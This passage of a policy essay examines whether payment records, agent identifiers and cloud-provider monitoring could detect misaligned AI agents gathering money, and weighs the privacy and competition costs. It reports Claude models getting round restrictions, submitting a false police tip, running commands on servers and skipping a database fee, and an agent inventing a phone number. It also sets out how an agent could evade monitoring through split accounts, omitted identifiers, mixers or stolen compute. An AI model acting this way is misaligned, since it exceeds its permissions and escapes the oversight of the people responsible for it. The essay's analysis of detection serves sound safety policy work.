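The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, uses identification numbers for large traders. Under its rule, brokers record a large trader's number and the time of each trade, and send this information to the SEC on request (SEC, 2011). Some brokers must also watch for customers who trade enough to need a number but haven't identified themselves. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the rule applies at the level of the ultimate parent company and forbids splitting up accounts to avoid being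 identified.

The futures programme passes all four tests for the danger it was built to detect. It sends a daily signal to staff whose job is to read it and who have the power to demand more information. The SEC's system is more useful for investigations than for early warning, because someone has to request the records first. An agent identifier could serve either purpose, depending on whether banks reported totals regularly or only when asked.

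Chan and colleagues cite the CFTC's programme as a precedent for collecting personal information about people whose activity exceeds a threshold. The CFTC combines accounts that have the same human or corporate controller. If a misaligned agent worked through accounts belonging to twenty unconnected customers, the forms would list twenty controllers, each with a modest total. To adapt the programme to AI agents, a regulator would need an identifier for the running agent as well as its principals, so that it could combine those accounts.

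### A record that nobody reads

Running totals, reports of refused payments and alerts to account holders can prompt an investigation. So can real-time monitoring by the deployer, such as the checks on large transactions that Chan and colleagues suggested. A monitor needs identifiers to know which payments to add together and mandates to know what the limit was, though neither gives a warning by itself. Registries and logs mostly help after someone has become suspicious and started investigating.

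A false tip that Anthropic's Claude sent to the Philadelphia police shows how long a record can exist before anyone notices it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages on 18 July when it filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

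CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. A copy had been in the website's records for more than two months without the police knowing. An agent identifier on the form would have saved time only if someone had opened the spam folder.

The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). The report, which did not concern payments, covers cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits, or reached data behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

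The cases involving a token or a fee come closest to involving money, and they are discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on payment records. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. A bank would have had no payment to examine.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A spending cap is also a restriction, so an agent with this habit might respond to a refused payment by looking for a free trial or another card, although the report contains no example of that. Rijo notes that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred, so readers can't tell how common the habit is or whether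 the delay in Philadelphia was typical.

Finding a few serious cases in logs can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of them. It missed the fourth, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts that Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

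A company can therefore go through an enormous archive if it has a model to do the reading, but in this case it did so months after the event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes something closer to an early warning, a classifier the company has built to watch for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It passes all four tests because a single company has the signal, the staff and the off-switch. Rijo reports that Anthropic's newer tools block every case in the October report, which is encouraging, though Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

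Payments rarely come with that advantage, because the bank and the deployer each hold only part of the record.

### Who is looking?

Nobody appears to have the job of watching payments for signs of a misaligned AI. Payment firms' staff look for fraud and money laundering, and close an alert once they have ruled out both. A bank that was still uneasy about an agent could report the account to the financial intelligence unit, but that office, like the payment firms, looks for crime.

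Official lists of risks have a similar gap. The summary of Davidovic and Tourpe's IMF note lists the traceability of authorisations, opacity, agents that all behave alike, cybersecurity, and unsettled questions of law and liability. It does not include agents accumulating money for their own purposes.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) notes that financial institutions' monitoring often relies on fixed rules, and that AI agents could spot unusual patterns sooner by analysing transactions continuously. Such software would not fill the gap by itself. Human supervisors would still have to be able to question its alerts, and someone would have to set it to flag an agent's growing balance even when no customer has lost anything.

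Few safety proposals name financial signals of a loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues give the fullest list, which includes odd billing and wallet activity, unusual purchases of computing power, and unexpected costs for running AI models. They treat these signals as a complement to other evidence, and found no institution that combines financial intelligence with network monitoring and AI expertise to look for a loss of control.

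The Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is the closest thing to an assigned observer. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it examined more than 183,000 transcripts that people shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, meaning that an AI pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. It uses conversations and similar records, not payments.

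Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and uses government AI safety institutes to get data that companies don't publish. Such a body could receive reports about agents' payments, but it would have to be built from scratch, and the paper's methods are untested. The researchers spent twelve weeks on the project and based much of it on 14 interviews.

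Companies that sell computing power may be better placed than banks to notice early that a misaligned AI is gathering money. An AI that gathers money to grow must eventually spend some of it on running models, and Bollinger and colleagues note that the most capable models run through a small number of cloud providers. Those providers see both the payment and what the customer does with the purchase, while a bank sees only that someone paid a cloud company. But the providers are not the organisations that currently watch for AI risks, and people can buy access to models under a pseudonym.

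A practical arrangement might start with the principal, who knows what the agent is supposed to be doing. The payment provider would send the principal payment totals and refused payments for all of the principal's agents. This would be cheap because providers already send their customers alerts. If the principal didn't answer or couldn't explain the activity, the provider would contact the deployer, which can read the log and stop the agent. A government institute would be needed mainly when the deployer had lost control or had reasons to keep quiet.

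### The best case for the measures

The measures are most promising when an honest company runs the misaligned agent, since the agent can't simply leave off its identifier. It might tamper with its own log, but it can't easily alter the records of a bank, a card network and a hosting company. Payment records therefore provide an independent check on what the agent and its deployer report.

Gathering money also takes repeated transactions. A single payment may look innocent, but an agent that wants to run hundreds of copies of itself has to keep paying for them, and each month's payments give someone another chance to notice. If it spreads its spending among many accounts to hide, it needs more identities, cards or wallets, and it may make mistakes with them. Regulators have also for years grouped accounts that share a controller.

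Even a modest chance of detecting a misaligned AI could justify these measures, because their other benefits would cover most of their cost. Companies have ordinary business reasons to track what their agents spend. The monthly total that helps a company find a misaligned agent would also help it find a software bug, a duplicate subscription or a dishonest employee.

### The best case against them

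An agent capable enough to be dangerous may also be capable enough to avoid these measures. It can omit its identifier if nothing attaches one automatically, work around fees as Claude did, or steal computing power. It can also stay within its mandate and wait. None of the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts came to light through a payment. Anyone with a limited monitoring budget would probably do better to spend it on transcripts and network traffic.

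AI agents may also come to leave less of a financial trail. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment by the CRUX project in which an AI agent developed and published an iPhone app for about $1,000. Partway through, it reorganised its work without being asked and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. An agent that can do that may need much less money to cause the same harm. The agent also made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs afterwards.

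False alarms are an equally serious problem. Anthropic's search needed a second review of 9.2 million transcripts to find four incidents, and Anthropic had the full text of what its models had done. A payment provider would have only amounts, dates and names. Thousands of growing businesses would also have rising balances, new suppliers and large server bills, and after a few hundred harmless cases, staff might start to dismiss alerts without checking them.

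Nobody has measured how often these measures would catch a misaligned agent or wrongly flag an aligned one. A deployer and a bank could find out by giving a test agent a small budget, telling it to accumulate money unnoticed, and seeing which alerts went off.

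## What would the proposals do to privacy and competition?

Even if payment monitoring were shown to catch misaligned agents, it would also cover everyone else's agents. In their visibility paper, Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over a wide variety of human activities, information about the agents "might be tantamount to information about the users". A log of everything an assistant bought, read and booked for someone in March would show much of what that person did that month.

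Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because everything an agent does passes through its deployer. Someone who shops in person leaves traces with dozens of companies, few of which have much of the record. Using an agent leaves the same traces and also gives the deployer a complete copy. Chan and colleagues fear that governments or deployers could abuse this to watch people's personal lives without good reason.

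### One day of purchases

Suppose a woman's agent has a persistent identifier, so it shows the same number to every business it deals with. It can pay with a debit card from one bank, a credit card from another, or a stablecoin wallet. This is an invented day:

| Time | What the agent does | How it pays | What the payment record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | Buys a pregnancy test from an online pharmacy | Debit card | $12 to a pharmacy |
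| 12:30 | Reads four employment lawyers' pages about unfair dismissal | No payment | Nothing |
| 13:00 | Books a consultation with one of the lawyers | Credit card | $150 to a law firm |
| 20:00 | Buys 30 queries about rents in another city | Stablecoins | Thirty one-cent transfers between two addresses |

The first bank can't see that she bought a pregnancy test. The second knows that she paid a law firm, but not why. The pharmacy knows what she bought, but doesn't know about the lawyer. If all these businesses stored the same agent number, anyone who obtained their records could use it to link them and conclude that she may be pregnant, is worried about her job and is thinking of moving, all of which would interest her employer.

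The identifier makes the least difference at the pharmacy and the law firm she hired. Both have her name and probably her email address, so a data broker could already match their records. It makes more difference to visits that would otherwise be anonymous. She didn't pay the three lawyers she decided not to hire, but Visa's method has agents sign their requests while browsing as well as when paying, so those lawyers could still receive the identifier. The data provider never learns her name, but the identifier would connect her wallet to her other activity that day.

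The keys in the card networks' directories don't expose her in this way, because each key belongs to a developer and all of that developer's customers share it. Governance researchers want an identifier for each running copy of an agent, which would help investigators find a copy that misbehaves but would also make her easier to follow for as long as her copy ran.

Deleting names from the records protects privacy less than one might expect. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card records for 1.1 million people and found that knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them.

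Cloud companies may be well placed to notice an AI buying computing power to grow, but relying on them has a similar drawback. Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of companies dominate this market, so monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Attackers could also steal whatever a cloud company with poor security had inferred about its customers.

### Old arguments and new ones

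Civil liberties groups appear to have written little so far about agents' payment records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief in the Perplexity case is about agents, but it addresses who may use a website, not what a bank may record. The best-developed privacy argument about agent identifiers comes from Chan and colleagues, who also proposed the identifiers.

Most other objections come from a much older dispute about what banks must report to the government. For example, Coin Center, an American cryptocurrency policy group, objected to a 2020 proposal to collect names on smaller transfers. According to Halvorsen (2026), in *FinCEN and Fed drop $250 crypto Travel Rule proposal*, the group warned that the change would expose more ordinary transactions to "warrantless financial surveillance". The complaint is that financial firms gather information for the government about customers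 nobody suspects, without needing a judge's approval.

This would apply directly to a law requiring banks to report agents' payments, but less well to an identifier that contains no name and is visible only to the shop and the card issuer. Even then, once companies had collected the records, a later government could order them to hand the records over.

### The crypto proposals that FinCEN dropped

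In the United States, opponents of financial surveillance have recently been winning this dispute. On 5 October, FinCEN (2026) withdrew two proposals on cryptocurrency, one on self-custodied wallets and one on mixing. A month later, it dropped a third, on cross-border transfers.

The December 2020 wallet proposal would have required banks and money services businesses to verify their customers' identities and file reports when a transaction involved a self-custodied wallet, as Ostroff explains in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* gives the thresholds as $3,000 for keeping records and $10,000 for reporting. A developer's $200 transfer from an exchange to an agent's wallet would have been well below both. If the agent later earned $12,000 and its owner cashed it out through an exchange, the exchange would have had to report the transaction.

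The Digital Chamber, a cryptocurrency industry body, wrote that the reporting required by the rule was technically impossible in most cases, because wallet addresses are pseudonymous and people can deal with each other without learning names. It also claimed that wallet users would have had to report on everyone they dealt with. This seems to overstate the proposal, since Ostroff and CryptoSlate both describe duties on banks and money services businesses. The practical objection is stronger, because a bank can ask its customer who owns the wallet at the other end but has few ways to check the answer. It would have just as much trouble if an AI agent controlled that wallet.

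The proposal had also been dormant for some time before the October notice formally ended it, and few people expected it to be revived. CryptoSlate reports that the Treasury listed it as withdrawn in April 2024, and Ostroff reported an official withdrawal that August.

A mixer pools coins from many users and pays them out again, which makes it hard to trace anyone's money. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) would have required American financial institutions to keep records of transactions involving mixing and report them. Daodu (2026), in *Treasury Just Chose Crypto Privacy Over Surveillance*, adds that the proposal covered mixing with a foreign connection. The reports would have included wallet addresses, transaction hashes (the codes that identify transactions on a blockchain) and internet addresses, and institutions would also have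 had to keep records of customers' identities.

FinCEN's scrapped crypto mixer rule was meant to fight ransomware (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*), but it might also have helped monitor AI agents. An agent could hide the link between its earnings and its spending by sending the money through a mixer, and a report from an exchange might then be one of the few signs that anything was wrong.

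Commenters warned of a chilling effect, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Kills Proposed Crypto Rules After Commenters Warn of Chilling Effect* (2026). People with lawful reasons for privacy might avoid lawful transactions if they expected someone to report them. FinCEN said it had considered the comments, but it attributed the withdrawal to the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and an effort to keep digital asset rules "fit-for-purpose". Daodu reports that the withdrawal notice also cites a July 2025 report by a presidential working group, which emphasised lawful users' right to transact privately. FinCEN kept its power to act against particular foreign mixers. Exchanges must still check their customers, screen them against sanctions lists and report suspicious activity.

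FinCEN and the Federal Reserve announced the third withdrawal on 6 November. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) describes two linked plans, a joint one on keeping records and a FinCEN one on passing customers' details along with a transfer. Both would have lowered the threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. They covered more than cryptocurrency. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* says the plan would have lowered the threshold for financial transactions across American borders and extended the requirements to cryptocurrency.

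In 2020, FinCEN argued that criminals were making smaller transfers partly to stay below the reporting threshold. According to Halvorsen, FinCEN now says that the plan sat idle for more than five years while the industry changed, and that it would want new public comment before trying again. A $250 threshold would still have been far too high for agents, since most x402 payments are for less than ten cents.

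FinCEN drafted all three proposals before agents made many payments, and withdrawing them barely changes what anyone can see of those payments today. The proposals matter more as a precedent, because a rule that made financial firms find out who controls an agent's wallet would closely resemble the 2020 wallet proposal. The same critics would probably oppose it for the same reasons. The current administration seems unlikely to write such a rule, and its proposed identity checks for stablecoin issuers leave out payments between self-custodied wallets.

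### How an agent could reveal less

An agent can prove some things about itself without exposing its principal, so privacy and visibility are partly compatible. But each available technique for doing this also limits what investigators can learn.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest giving each merchant a different identifier for the same agent. The deployer's software could compute each identifier from a secret and the merchant's name, so the pharmacy would see the same identifier at every visit and the law firm would see a different one. The pharmacy could still block an agent that had caused trouble the week before. However, only the holder of the secret could add up an agent's spending across businesses, which would be necessary to catch the forty sub-agents in the earlier example. If the deployer held the secret, everyone else would have to trust the deployer to check. The technique also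 wouldn't protect the woman if she gave both businesses the same email address.

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a bank gives its customer a signed credential that contains a name, an address and a date of birth. When the customer's agent orders wine, it can prove that the bank signed a credential with a date of birth at least 21 years ago. The shop learns only that the buyer is old enough. An agent could prove in the same way that its mandate covers a $30 book, without disclosing that it may spend $10,000 a month.

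If the order later turned out to be part of a fraud, the shop would have no name to give to the police. A designer could include an encrypted name that only a court-appointed body could unlock, but then customers would have to trust that body. Misaligned agents would also be harder to detect early. Nobody yet knows which questions would expose one, and a shop that receives only the answers to its own questions has no other details in which someone might later notice an odd pattern.

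Personhood credentials would help with a different problem, telling undeclared agents from human customers. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government, check that someone is a real person and give that person one credential. The person could then prove to any website that they hold a valid credential without revealing who they are. Each website would see a different pseudonym, and the issuer and the websites could not link these pseudonyms even if they worked together.

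A payment service could use the credentials to allow each person only one account. To open forty accounts, an AI would then need credentials from forty people, which are much harder to get than forty invented names. Adler and colleagues also suggest that a person could use a credential to show that an agent acts for a real person. But the service would not learn who that person is, so an investigator couldn't use the credential to find someone responsible. The credential also can't show who is using it, because people could sell their credentials or lend them to an agent they trust too much. If there were several issuers, one person could collect several credentials.

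Another approach is to keep fuller records but restrict who sees them. Chan and colleagues suggest varying both the detail of the records and the number that someone may read, and giving each reader the minimum needed for a legitimate purpose. For agents' payments, a supervisor's access might work in stages like these:

| What the supervisor sees | When | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending by each deployer's agents, with small random errors added to protect individuals | Routinely | One unusual agent among a million |
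| Individual payments without names | When an agent's spending passes a set amount | An agent that stays below the amount or divides its spending among identifiers |
| The principal's name and the relevant log entries | After an independent adjudicator agrees that there is a compelling need | Whatever the agent does during the wait |

The wait could matter a great deal if an agent can gather resources in hours. But a payment provider could hold a suspicious transfer without knowing whose it was, and the adjudicator could decide afterwards whether anyone may find out. So staged access probably gives up less early warning than the other techniques. It also offers the weakest protection against a government that ignores its own rules, because the full records still exist. As a partial answer, Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives would decide how others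 may use the data.

The proposals would also limit what companies collect, based on how risky the agent's activity is. A general duty to keep agents' logs would force some model suppliers to break their promise to business customers not to store inputs or outputs. This is another reason to limit the duty to large or unusual payments.

### Who decides which agents may pay?

The woman in the example could keep her activities out of any deployer's logs by running a downloaded model on her own computer. But her agent might then be unable to buy anything, depending on who decides which agents to trust. Chan and colleagues warn that if useful services turned away agents from uncertified deployers, people would feel strong pressure to use certified deployers. Those companies might keep needlessly detailed logs, perhaps because a government wanted them to, and their agents might work badly in a language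 with few speakers. If only a few companies ran most agents, a fault at one could do widespread damage.

In 2026, private companies make most of the decisions about who can register an agent. Visa and Mastercard choose which developers may enter their directories, and someone who runs an agent at home may not have the business number that Visa asks for at registration. The home user's agent could still pay with an ordinary card number, as if it were the cardholder, but it might get stuck at a security check that shops skip for certified agents. This gives hobbyists a reason to disguise their agents, even though the system is meant to make agents visible.

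Large shops also make their own decisions. Amazon blocked Muse even though it belongs to Meta, so a powerful owner doesn't guarantee admission.

Regulators have mostly not intervened. The British regulator's November guidance lets banks choose how they recognise agents. A cautious bank might accept only agents certified by Visa or Mastercard, because that choice is the easiest to defend. If most banks did the same, the two networks would control which agents could pay in Britain without any regulator having given them that role.

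The networks have good reasons to be selective, since few of the entries in the open ERC-8004 registry describe an agent that offers any service. Neither network appears to publish how many applicants it has refused or why, so it is hard to tell whether they are already shutting out open-source developers.

As a remedy, Chan and colleagues suggest that open-source software attach an identifier to a self-run agent and that an independent organisation certify for free that the identifier is valid. Their model is Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues websites' security certificates. Website owners used to pay for most certificates and install them by hand. Let's Encrypt's software automatically checks that an applicant controls a web address, for instance by looking there for a file it has specified, and then issues the certificate for free. Chan and colleagues credit it with a large part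 in spreading secure connections.

An equivalent system for agents might let the owner's software create a key, prove that it controls the key, and receive a certificate that any shop could check. No company would have to approve of the owner or the model.

But a certificate that anyone can get doesn't show that the holder is honest. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, so fraudulent websites have its certificates too. A free certificate would let a shop recognise an agent it had dealt with before and block one that had misbehaved. But a misaligned AI could get a certificate as easily as a hobbyist could, and could get another after being blocked. A bank that wants to know who is responsible for an agent needs someone to check a person's identity, which is harder to do automatically and free of charge.

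Banks have already done that check on their account holders. A bank could issue a customer a credential for a self-run agent, so the customer wouldn't need a large deployer or a card network's approval of the software. The bank would vouch only for the person, so a shop might limit such agents to small purchases until they had built up a record. Combined with changing identifiers, the credential would let the woman buy her pregnancy test without giving a deployer a log of the purchase. It would not help people without bank accounts or show how the model behaves.

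An independent certifier would also need other companies to accept its certificates. When Let's Encrypt began, browsers trusted it because an established certificate authority, IdenTrust, had vouched for it. A certifier of agents would need similar help from Visa, Mastercard or the largest shops. They have less reason to give it, since it would weaken their control over which agents can buy. A competition regulator could require the card networks to publish their admission criteria and accept any certifier that met them. Chan and colleagues add that open-source identifier software will probably need outside money and technical support to succeed.
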